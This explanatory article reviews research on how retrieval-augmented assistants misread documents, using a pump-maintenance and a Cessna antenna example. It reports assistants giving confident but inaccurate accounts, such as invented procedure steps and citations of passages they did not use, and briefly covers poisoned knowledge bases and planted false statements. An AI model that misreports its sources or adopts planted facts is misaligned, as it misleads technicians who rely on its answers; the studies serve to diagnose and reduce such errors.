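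The researchers then used a probe on the questions that each model got wrong. Across the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the probe read the correct obligation from the activations in about 32% of cases, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight obligations at random. In a related test, they pushed the activations towards whichever obligation the probe had read, and accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. This suggests that some models' activations contained the right answer in a usable form even though the models answered wrongly, but the probe did not find the right answer for most errors.

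In a variation closer to the pump manuals, the obligation held only within a stated part of the text, much as an instruction may hold only for one model of pump. In Pythia-1.4B, a small model, the probe then did little better than guessing when the answer was wrong. This suggests that a tie with a stated scope is harder to keep than a plain one, but a single small model is weak evidence.

Larger models are better at binding, which means keeping track of which details belong together. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then had them complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. Several large open models often chose the wrong word, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither of which is the newest model now, mostly chose correctly. When the researchers wrote each fact as its own sentence,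 most of the models were nearly perfect. Manuals usually state one instruction at a time, so models should rarely make this mistake when reading them.

Stronger models can still pick the wrong item when several fit. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested agents that could send email, change calendars and delete documents. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong item. When asked to delete an old launch plan, an agent would pick one of several, even though the request didn't specify which. An assistant faces the same ambiguity when a technician asks about "the pump" at a site with both pump models.

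### One relevant passage among similar ones

Binding experiments use artificial lists. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) instead examined models reading real search results, on four sets of general-knowledge questions. They sorted passages into three kinds: relevant passages, which support the right answer; distracting passages, which resemble the question but do not support the answer; and random passages, which were retrieved for a different question.

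They compared the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. In Llama 4, random passages were distinguishable by layer 23. Relevant and distracting passages stayed closely mixed until about layer 35, and even the final layer did not separate them completely. Manual A is a distracting passage for a question about the model 300. It is probably more distracting than most in the study because it gives a complete procedure for the same alarm.

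The effect on answers depended on whether the model could already answer the question without documents. The table shows accuracy on the questions it could not answer without them, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Relevant passage alone | With three distracting passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 60.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama4-17B | 60.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.1% | 48.6% |

Accuracy fell for every model on every set, by 8 to 24 points. On questions the models could answer from memory, the average loss was 5 to 6 points. Questions about an organisation's private manuals are among the harder ones, because a model is unlikely to have learned those manuals in training.

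Yeh and Li draw a more favourable conclusion. They stress that one relevant passage "anchors" the model, keeping its internal state close to what it would be without the distracting passages. Their comparison supports this, since Gemma correctly answered 0.7% of the hard questions in one set with distracting passages alone, against 57.1% when a relevant passage was there too. Finding Manual B therefore helps a great deal, even alongside distracting passages. But it does not prevent a loss of 12 to 16 points, which is large for somebody following a maintenance procedure.

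### Right facts, wrong rule

The most direct study of the pump problem concerns rules. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, investigated what they call rule-scope misapplication, in which a model applies a valid rule to a question outside the rule's scope. They write applicability as a formula:

Applicable(r, T) ≡ σ(r) covers scope(T)

Here r is a rule, σ(r) is its documented scope, T is the task, and scope(T) is the scope of the answer the user wants. The formula does not account for whether the rule is true or whether the facts fit it.

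In their example, a user asks which licence covers most Android software. The correct answer is Apache 2.0. One retrieved document says that patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are an exception and are licensed under GPLv2. Another explains that the kernel is part of the Android platform. Both documents are accurate, and the exception is explicitly limited to kernel patches. The model still answers "GPLv2", which the documents would have supported if the user had asked about kernel patches.

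A filter that judges documents without considering the question cannot solve this, because the same document can be right for one question and wrong for another. Fan and colleagues tested this on three language models with 240 pairs of questions, one inside a rule's scope and one outside it. When given documents built to mislead them, the models gave the intended wrong answer in 70.8% of responses to the question outside the scope. About 85% of responses to the question inside the scope were correct. With ordinary evidence, the same wrong answer appeared only 1.2% of the time. Because the documents were built to mislead, the 70.8% rate does not measure how often assistants make this mistake in everyday use, but the experiment is useful for showing what changes the rate.

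The wording of a rule's scope affected the error rate much more than how the text was divided into documents. When the researchers stated the scope more clearly, without changing the facts or the number and order of the documents, the error rate fell from 70.8% to 22.6%. A general reminder to mind the scope helped far less. Splitting the same text into more documents, or joining it into fewer, changed the error rate by at most 2.7 points. Hidden scope was not the main cause of the errors, since the rule's scope was already visible in 95.4% of the prompts.

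Fan and colleagues then asked the models directly whether the rule applied to the question. In 76.2% of the cases where a model had given the tempting wrong answer, the same model said that the rule did not apply. Among cases that had passed an independent check of the documents and questions, the figure was 74.7%, or 281 of 376. The models were not simply rejecting every rule, since their accuracy was between 82% and 85% when averaged equally over rules that applied and rules that did not. They could usually recognise a rule's limit when asked about it, but often failed to apply it when answering the original question.

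The researchers used this finding to design an applicability check. In the first call, the model works out what the question requires, lists the rules in the retrieved passages with their scopes, and judges which ones apply. In the second call, it writes the answer and may use only the rules that passed. The table compares this check with others, all of which also used two calls.

| Check | Tempting wrong answer given | Correct on legitimate questions |
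|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screen each passage | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Check the facts | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| Ask the model to check again | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Judge the passages as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
| Check alignment with the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Check each rule's applicability | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Checking the facts achieved little because the facts were true. The applicability check did best, though it lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by three points. It worked only when the answer was limited to the rules judged applicable. When the model judged applicability but could still use any rule, the error rate was still 52.7%. A later section on prevention covers how to use the check in a working assistant.

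The check could also fail by misreading the question, missing a rule or its scope, judging a rule wrongly, or producing an answer that did not follow the verdict. When the researchers replaced the automatic readings and judgments with audited ones, errors fell from 16.4% to 5.4%. The remaining errors occurred even though the model had been told correctly which rules to use.

### A date that did not reach the answer

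*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building regulations, reports the same gap in a small test that used only official documents and no tempting ones. The test took place on 12 September 2026, eighteen days before certain amendments came into force.

Two of the three document collections contained those amendments. On each of these, the assistant answered one of five timing questions by presenting a rule that was not yet in force as the current one. It had retrieved the governing document but left the rule's start date out of its answer. When asked directly whether a rule was in force, the assistant answered correctly. Two further questions asked which document a particular value came from, and the assistant named the wrong document on all three collections. In at least one case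 it credited the value to an older edition that contained the same number.

There were too few questions to estimate a rate, but the pattern matches what Fan and colleagues found under much less natural conditions. The model used the limit only when the question was about it, and most people who ask how wide a staircase must be do not also ask when the rule takes effect.

### Finding a conflict that nobody has pointed out

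A model should easily recognize that "close the valve" and "leave the valve open" conflict when asked to compare them. Writing a safe procedure from three passages is harder, because the model must first find those two statements and notice that they concern the same valve. Hossain and Karmaker (2026) measured how much harder in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*. They tested 14 open models on about 22,000 pairs of texts, each pair on the same subject, drawn from news, political writing and reviews of scientific papers.

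They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct items that the model reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model reports every real conflict but half of the conflicts it reports are not real, it has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 67%. Gemma-4-31B was the best model overall.

| What the model received | Shared information | Conflicts |
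|---|---|---|
| Two statements, with the question of how they relate | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| The relevant statements from both texts, to be matched | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| The two complete texts | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The model was good at recognising a conflict when given the two statements, but much worse at finding one in the complete texts. The gap was wider for smaller models. Qwen-3-8B, for example, scored 75.1% on conflicts when given the two statements and 18.5% when given the complete texts.

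Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Judging two statements is a yes-or-no question, so even guesses earn a decent score, while extraction requires the model to copy the right words. In a sample of 300 errors by Gemma, 22.7% involved relevant content with the wrong wording or extent, 21.7% were omissions, and in 13.3% the model linked the wrong statements together. Language models produced the reference answers, though human checkers agreed with most of them. Still, the middle row of the table shows that matching statements is difficult even when the model doesn't have to search for them.

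Training can narrow the gap. After training on examples of the task, Qwen-3-8B reached 50.8% on conflicts, slightly above the much larger Gemma. An ordinary assistant has a harder task than either model because nobody asks it to list conflicts. The technician asks for a procedure, and a list of steps has no natural place to note that one manual contradicts another.

The passages in the prompt may also leave gaps, and the model's own memory then becomes another source, as the next section explains.

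### Signs of merging in an answer

A reader who has only the finished answer can look for several signs:

- Neighbouring steps cite different documents. This can be legitimate, as with a site-wide rule on eye protection, but each document then has to cover the user's case.
- A step depends on something that the answer never does. The 15-minute wait in the pump example belongs after switching off the power, and no step switches off the power.
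- The answer states a rule without the limit in its source. The cited passage may contain words such as "only", "except", "for model 200" or "from 30 September" that the answer leaves out.
- The answer gives two values for one thing, such as a warranty of both 24 and 12 months.
- The name of a part or menu changes between steps, or the user cannot find it on the product.
- The assistant contradicts itself when the user asks about a single step, for example "Does closing the inlet valve apply to the model 300?" A "no" is a clear warning. A "yes" is weaker evidence, since the models in Fan and colleagues' study misjudged a fair number of rules even when asked directly.

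A merged step can also lack every sign visible on the page, as step 1 of the pump answer does when the assistant gives no citations.

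## Why missing steps are filled in and stated with confidence

In step 5 of the pump answer, the assistant tells the technician to log the alarm in the maintenance console. This step can't have come from merging sources, because none of the retrieved passages mentions a console. Manual B's procedure is complete without it and ends when the operator holds Reset for 10 seconds. The step seems to belong only because many maintenance procedures end with a record of the work, and language models are trained on a great many of those procedures.

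### Copying and recall inside the model

A language model can draw on the passages in its prompt and on parametric knowledge, which is what its parameters retain from training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that handle each source.

Some of a transformer's attention heads mostly copy information from earlier tokens. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what the model learned in training. The heads and networks add their output to a running vector, and the model then uses this vector to compute the probability of each possible next token.

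The researchers scored how much each part contributed to an answer. For an attention head, the score is:

E = cos(e, x)

Here x is the model's final-layer vector for the newest token. To get e, one takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight and averages their final-layer vectors. A high E means that the new token is close in meaning to the passage text that the head picked out. For a feed-forward network, the score is:

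P = JSD(q_before, q_after)

The two q's are the next-token probabilities that the running vector would give just before and just after the network adds its output. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they differ and is 0 when they are identical. Suppose the assistant has just written "Hold Reset for 10 seconds" and the passages support ending the list there. If a feed-forward network shifts the probabilities towards "Log", its P is high.

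The main experiment used Llama2-7B-chat and a set of answers in which human annotators had marked unsupported and contradictory content. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average E in the faithful answers than in the faulty ones. In the later layers, P was higher in the faulty answers. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually attended to the right text but the model lost the information afterwards.

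To test for a causal link, the researchers added noise to the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward networks most associated with errors. Both changes affected how well the model predicted faithful answers much more than the same changes to other parts did. This is good evidence that these parts matter for faithful answers, but only indirect evidence that they cause faulty ones. Given one faulty and one faithful answer, a detector built from the two scores would rank the faulty one as more suspect only 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and are now old.

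### When memory and the passages disagree

*ReDeEP* describes memory crowding out correct passages, but wrong facts in the prompt can also override correct memory. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, kept each question fixed and changed only the facts supplied with it. On questions that a model had answered correctly with no supplied facts, Qwen3.5-35B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0% when the prompt contained wrong facts, although the instructions allowed both models to use their own knowledge. Llama repeated or produced a wrong answer about 20% of the time and otherwise mostly abstained.

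One published technique, AdaCAD, strengthens the influence of the supplied text when that text changes the model's predictions the most. It raised Llama's wrong answers on these questions from about 20% to 70%, largely by replacing abstentions. Yet when the supplied facts were right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method the researchers tried with Llama. Pham Van and Tran explain why a fixed policy of trusting either source has this weakness:

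S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

The score S is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and π is the share of prompts in which the supplied text gives the right answer. S(1) is the policy's score when the text is right, and S(0) is its score when the text is wrong. For example, a hypothetical policy that scores 70 on right texts and −60 on wrong ones averages 57 if 90% of the texts are right, but only 5 if half of them are.

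π depends on whether the text gives the right answer to the question at hand, so it may not be close to 1 even if an organisation has approved all its documents. For example, Manual A is correct, but it gives a wrong answer to a question about the model 300.

The instructions in the prompt also matter. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. A strict instruction told the model to prioritize the documents even when they seemed mistaken, while a softer one let the model's prior knowledge override the documents. The table shows how often models adopted the planted answer on one set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement in the passage.

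| Systems | Documents first | Prior knowledge may override |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across three question sets, the strict instruction raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. With unedited passages, the choice of instruction barely changed average accuracy on the trivia set.

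The strict instruction did poorly in that test, but the result applies only partly to private manuals. Zhou and colleagues measured the harm on questions that the models could already answer, whereas a model is unlikely to have memorized the correct reset procedure for one company's pump. Putting the documents first is therefore still sensible for the technician's assistant, but it doesn't prevent the error in step 5. No passage contradicts logging the alarm, so a model can follow the documents wherever they conflict with its memory and still add that step.

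### Relevant passages that do not settle the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguish relevant passages from sufficient ones, which contain enough information to support a definite, plausible answer. For example, if someone asks which country Ali lives in, a passage stating only that Ali lives in Paris is relevant but not sufficient, because it could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas. A second statement, that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, provides enough information to answer France.

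The researchers used a language model to label passages as sufficient or not. The model was right on 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. They then tested several models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Adding passages improved overall accuracy, but the models also declined to answer less often.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
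| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is expected, since a model that has found the answer no longer needs to decline. But in one set, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages, and all the models gave many wrong answers in such cases instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any extra text may make a model more confident, but they did not test this explanation. The models they studied date from 2024.

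The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess correctly. In other cases, the model's memory supplied a link missing from the passages, or the passages filled a gap in its memory. Blocking every answer based on insufficient passages would stop the wrong ones, but it would also give up the advantage that Lewis and colleagues saw in gap-filling. A technician, though, can't tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones without another source.

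The models also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, usually giving wrong answers more often than they abstained. Step 5 is a mistake of this kind, because the prompt contained Manual B's whole procedure. Better retrieval would not have prevented the addition.

### Removing an antenna from a Cessna 172

A case from aircraft maintenance shows what happens when the procedure itself is missing. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The assistant stored each page as an image and passed the five best matches for each question to GPT-4.1. The search worked well, returning 93% of the correct pages in its top five results across 400 test questions.

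One question was how to remove a VHF radio antenna from the aircraft. The procedure is on page 337, but the search returned pages 338, 331, 339, 726 and 725. Page 338 has only a diagram of the antenna installation, yet GPT-4.1 wrote a five-step procedure.

| Manual, page 337 | GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the MASTER switch to OFF | Missing |
| 2. Remove the four screws and washers | Step 2, without the number of screws |
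| 3. Pull the antenna away to disconnect the coaxial connector | Step 1 disconnects the connector, and step 3 lifts off the antenna |
| No such step | Step 4: remove the gasket, if there is one |
| No such step | Step 5: check for remaining hardware and remove it |

The parts in the answer are real. A diagram can show a connector, screws, washers and a gasket, but it does not usually show the order for removing them, and it gives no reason to mention a switch elsewhere in the aircraft. The model probably took the order from its general knowledge of how people remove such parts. The answer left out the instruction to switch off the power and put the last step first.

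The answer did begin with a note that it relied on figures and diagrams. An experienced technician might take that note as a warning, but it could equally be read as a citation. The answer included no statement that the written procedure was missing. Ha and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how a search error spreads, so it does not show how often a missing page leads to an invented procedure.

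### How training and grading reward a guess

GPT-4.1 could have replied that the pages showed the antenna but not how to remove it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models so often guess, covering two stages of training. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For the judging task, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that:

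err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_IIV is its error rate on the judging task ("Is It Valid") when its own probabilities are used to judge statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

Birthdays are a good example because they can't be inferred from anything else about a person. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V| / |E|, is tiny. If the model does no better than a coin toss at judging unfamiliar birthdays, its error rate on that task, err_IIV, is about one half, and nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.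 Whether a particular site logs its pump alarms in a console is the same sort of fact, because it can't be inferred from general training data.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn this imitator into a useful assistant, and it could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would be better.

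If a wrong answer is penalized by c, an answer given with confidence p scores p − (1 − p)c on average, and "I don't know" always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty at t / (1 − t). Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score of an answer.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
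|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for abstaining, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still rank below a fair answer that contains errors. Training can also include this incentive to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving the correct number on mathematics problems and gives it no reward for declining to answer.

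When retrieval fails to find the answer, a guess still has some chance of earning a point. This fits the antenna case well, since the user asked for a procedure and most tests would give zero to an honest reply that the pages do not contain one.

Right-or-wrong grading explains step 5 less well, because the assistant could have stopped after step 4 without declining to answer, and such grading gives no bonus for an extra step. A preference for full, assured answers seems a better explanation. In one common form of post-training, people compare answers and a second model is trained to predict which ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which reviews earlier research, people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and language models that grade answers favour longer ones even when those contain errors. A closing step makes an answer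 longer and makes it seem more complete, but no study cited here has tested whether that is why such steps appear.

### Objections and replies

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the grading explanation altogether. It argues that a language model has to produce some token at each step and has no mechanism for detecting that its answer lacks a basis. On this view, "I don't know" is another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts, so better benchmarks may change how often the phrase appears without making it appear when an answer lacks a basis.

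OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, disputes that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also presents evaluation as only part of the cause. In a talk about the research paper, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the errors to zero. That is true but of little practical use, since a model that always abstained would also make no errors. The practical question is whether a model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty.

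There is evidence that models have some internal guide to whether they know an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Comparing the answers automatically could have revealed the problem. Pham Van and Tran used this kind of comparison to improve answers. They had models write down relevant facts six times before answering, counted how often each fact recurred, and gave the models these notes to use when writing the answer. On questions where the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 8.2% to 67.0% and Llama's from 12.0% to 32.2%.

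But checking for consistency would not necessarily catch step 5. If most maintenance procedures end with a log entry, the model may add one on all six attempts, whether or not Manual B includes it.

Abstention has also proved hard to teach by example. Joren and colleagues trained models on questions where "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, and one, Mistral 3, abstained more but also gave fewer correct answers. These results support a milder version of the objection, that a model can learn the phrase without reliably learning when to use it. The experiment does not test Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change the scores.

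*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, also treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random, then measure errors, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. This caution seems right, because the arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring but does not show how much of the guessing in real assistants comes from that scoring.

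Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of an error is limited because it depends only on the prompt and the response. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, that answer is not an error under their theory. A technician who writes "the pump" and gets the procedure for the wrong model is in much the same position.

### How often assistants decline

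*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked them questions about the news. The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers to a core set of questions, most often with the sources.

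The two refusal rates come from different groups of broadcasters. In the BBC's part of the research, where the comparison is fairer, the number of refusals fell from 13 to one. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots' non-response rate on its tests fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and linked this drop to the arrival of live web search and to a rise in false answers.

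However, fewer refusals do not necessarily mean worse answers. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% over the same period. Many of the questions were also easy, such as how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup, and refusing to answer them would have been a fault. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions deserved a refusal. The journalists' comments are more informative. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, filled the gap with explanation instead of giving a simple "we don't know".

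More recent models differ widely in how they handle questions they cannot answer. Live in the Future, a technology site, lists 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without documents. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among questions a model did not get right, so abstaining lowers it. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones. The ranking might also change once the prompt includes passages, as it did in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro went from abstaining the most to abstaining the least.

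### What confident wording reveals

Manuals are full of commands such as "close", "vent" and "hold", so the most probable wording for any step in a procedure is also a command, whatever the step's source. In the pump answer, step 2 comes from Manual B and step 5 isn't in any of the documents, but both are worded equally firmly.

Bayes' rule shows why such wording is uninformative:

odds of support after reading = odds before × P(firm wording | supported) / P(firm wording | unsupported)

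Four of the five pump steps have support, so the odds that a step picked at random is supported are 4 to 1. If the assistant always uses firm wording, supported and unsupported steps are equally likely to be worded firmly, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If another assistant hedged half of its unsupported steps and only 5% of its supported ones, a hedged step would have a 29% chance of support and a firm one 88%. Wording is informative only if the assistant's hedging depends on the evidence. Even then, it would indicate only whether a step has support, and a supported step may still not apply.

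Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied what unsupported statements look like in practice. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. In the summer of 2025, they asked three tools five questions, from broad to very specific, with 10, 100 or all 300 documents loaded. ChatGPT could not load all 300, which left 40 answers.

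Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that searches the user's documents and attaches citations. Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations and search. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also used search, and NotebookLM's 13% is two answers out of 15. If all three tools were equally prone to the error, NotebookLM would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. One researcher marked all the answers.

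In most of the errors, the tools added confident remarks about a document's purpose or audience that had no basis in its text, or turned one person's opinion into a general fact, rather than inventing names or numbers. For instance, a senator's view of TikTok became a plain statement about its dangers. Hagar and colleagues conclude that names and figures are likely to be accurate and that readers should look harder at the interpretation connecting them.

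In a procedure, the equivalent places are the order of the steps and the reasons given for them. The Cessna answer, for example, describes disconnecting the coaxial connector first as "essential to electrically isolate the antenna from the avionics system". The manual's procedure gives no such reason and leaves the connector until last. Its first step, which the answer left out, is to switch off the power.

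## Finding out which document an answer came from

Someone has to compare each step of the answer with the documents, because a step can be worded firmly whatever its source. This requires the question, the answer, the log of retrieved passages and the original documents, but no special software.

### Tracing one answer by hand

1. Write down the user's case, including the product model, the task, the site and the date.
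2. Split the answer into single instructions. "Vent the casing to below 2 bar" contains an action and a value, and both need a source.
3. For each instruction, look for every retrieved passage that supports it, whatever the assistant cites.
4. Open the document that each passage came from and compare its scope with the user's case. The scope may be on the cover or in a chapter heading.
5. Find the governing document and read its whole procedure against the answer. Note any step that the answer moves or leaves out.
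6. Mark every instruction that has no source.

Searching for an answer's exact wording is an unreliable way to find the passage that supports it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advises people checking single sentences of AI-written research reports to search for paraphrases of the key terms. A search for "close the inlet valve" would miss a manual that says "shut the suction valve".

Reading the governing document from start to finish is the only part of the trace that finds omissions, because a missing step leaves no words in the answer to look up. The missing step may be on a page that the search never returned, as with the power-off step in the Cessna answer.

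For the pump answer, the trace gives this result:

| Instruction | Supporting passage | Does its scope cover the case? | Manual B's procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the inlet valve | Manual A | No, it covers the model 200 | The valve stays open | Reject |
| 2. Vent the casing to below 2 bar | Manual B | Yes | The same | Keep |
| 3. Wait 15 minutes | Document C | It covers the model but not the task | No wait | Reject |
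| 4. Hold Reset for 10 seconds | Manual B | Yes | The same | Keep |
| 5. Log the alarm in the maintenance console | None | Nothing to check | No such step | Mark as having no source |
| Missing from the answer: leave the inlet valve open | Manual B | Yes | First step | Restore |

Once the trace has identified Manual B, the technician should follow the procedure there instead of crossing out the rejected steps in the answer. The two steps that remain do not mention the valve, so a technician who had already closed it would vent the casing with the valve in the wrong position. Only somebody who knows the site can settle step 5.

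The trace has to go back to the original text because some assistants summarise the retrieved passages before the model writes its answer, and an answer can match the summary well but have little basis in the document. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method that cut passages to about 8% of their length. According to an automatic check, the summaries supported 86% of the citations but the source text supported only 12%. The same language model located the source text and rated the support, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones, so the true gap could be smaller.

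### Support, influence and the governing document

If the assistant had cited Manual A for step 1, the technician could ask three different things about that citation.

| Question | How to answer it | Manual A and "close the inlet valve" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support the statement? | Read the passage | Yes |
| Did the passage influence the statement? | Remove it and measure the change | Yes, on the invented figures below |
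| Is this the governing document? | Compare its scope with the user's case | No |

A citation of Manual B for "vent the casing" would pass the checks for support and governance even if the model had written those words from its general knowledge of pumps and added the citation afterwards.

In that case, the instruction is right and the manual confirms it, so whether the manual influenced the answer hardly matters to the technician. But it matters to whoever maintains the assistant, because a step the model produces from memory may stay the same when the organisation replaces Manual B with a new edition. And if models cite passages they did not use, a citation alone is weak evidence that the answer came from the approved text.

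### Citations that models attach afterwards

Some systems write an answer first and then look for sources. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations cannot show how the model reached its answer. Other systems have the model write citations along with the answer, so the citations can reflect the documents it used. The published version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), calls a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it.

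To test for that effect, the researchers used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It answered 1,444 real questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for the actor's name, alongside its original sources.

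| Passage that received the phrase | Runs in which the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalization and suggest that the model answers from memory, then looks for matching words to cite. The 57% figure is probably too high because it leaves out runs in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Including them lowers the rate to 39% of 702 runs. When the model received only the altered passage, it still produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of the cases tested, so some of these passages may have contained a usable hint.

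Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each run with one that lacked the planted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model at first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

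Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible.

Part of the difference between 57% and 14% may come from the rules for citing. Command-R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, and cited three on average, so it could cite a planted passage along with others. Khan and Bhuyan's models had to choose exactly one passage per sentence. Both figures come from tests with planted words, so they aren't error rates for ordinary documents. But manuals for related products repeat one another's phrases, so a model that matches words has many chances to cite the wrong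 one.

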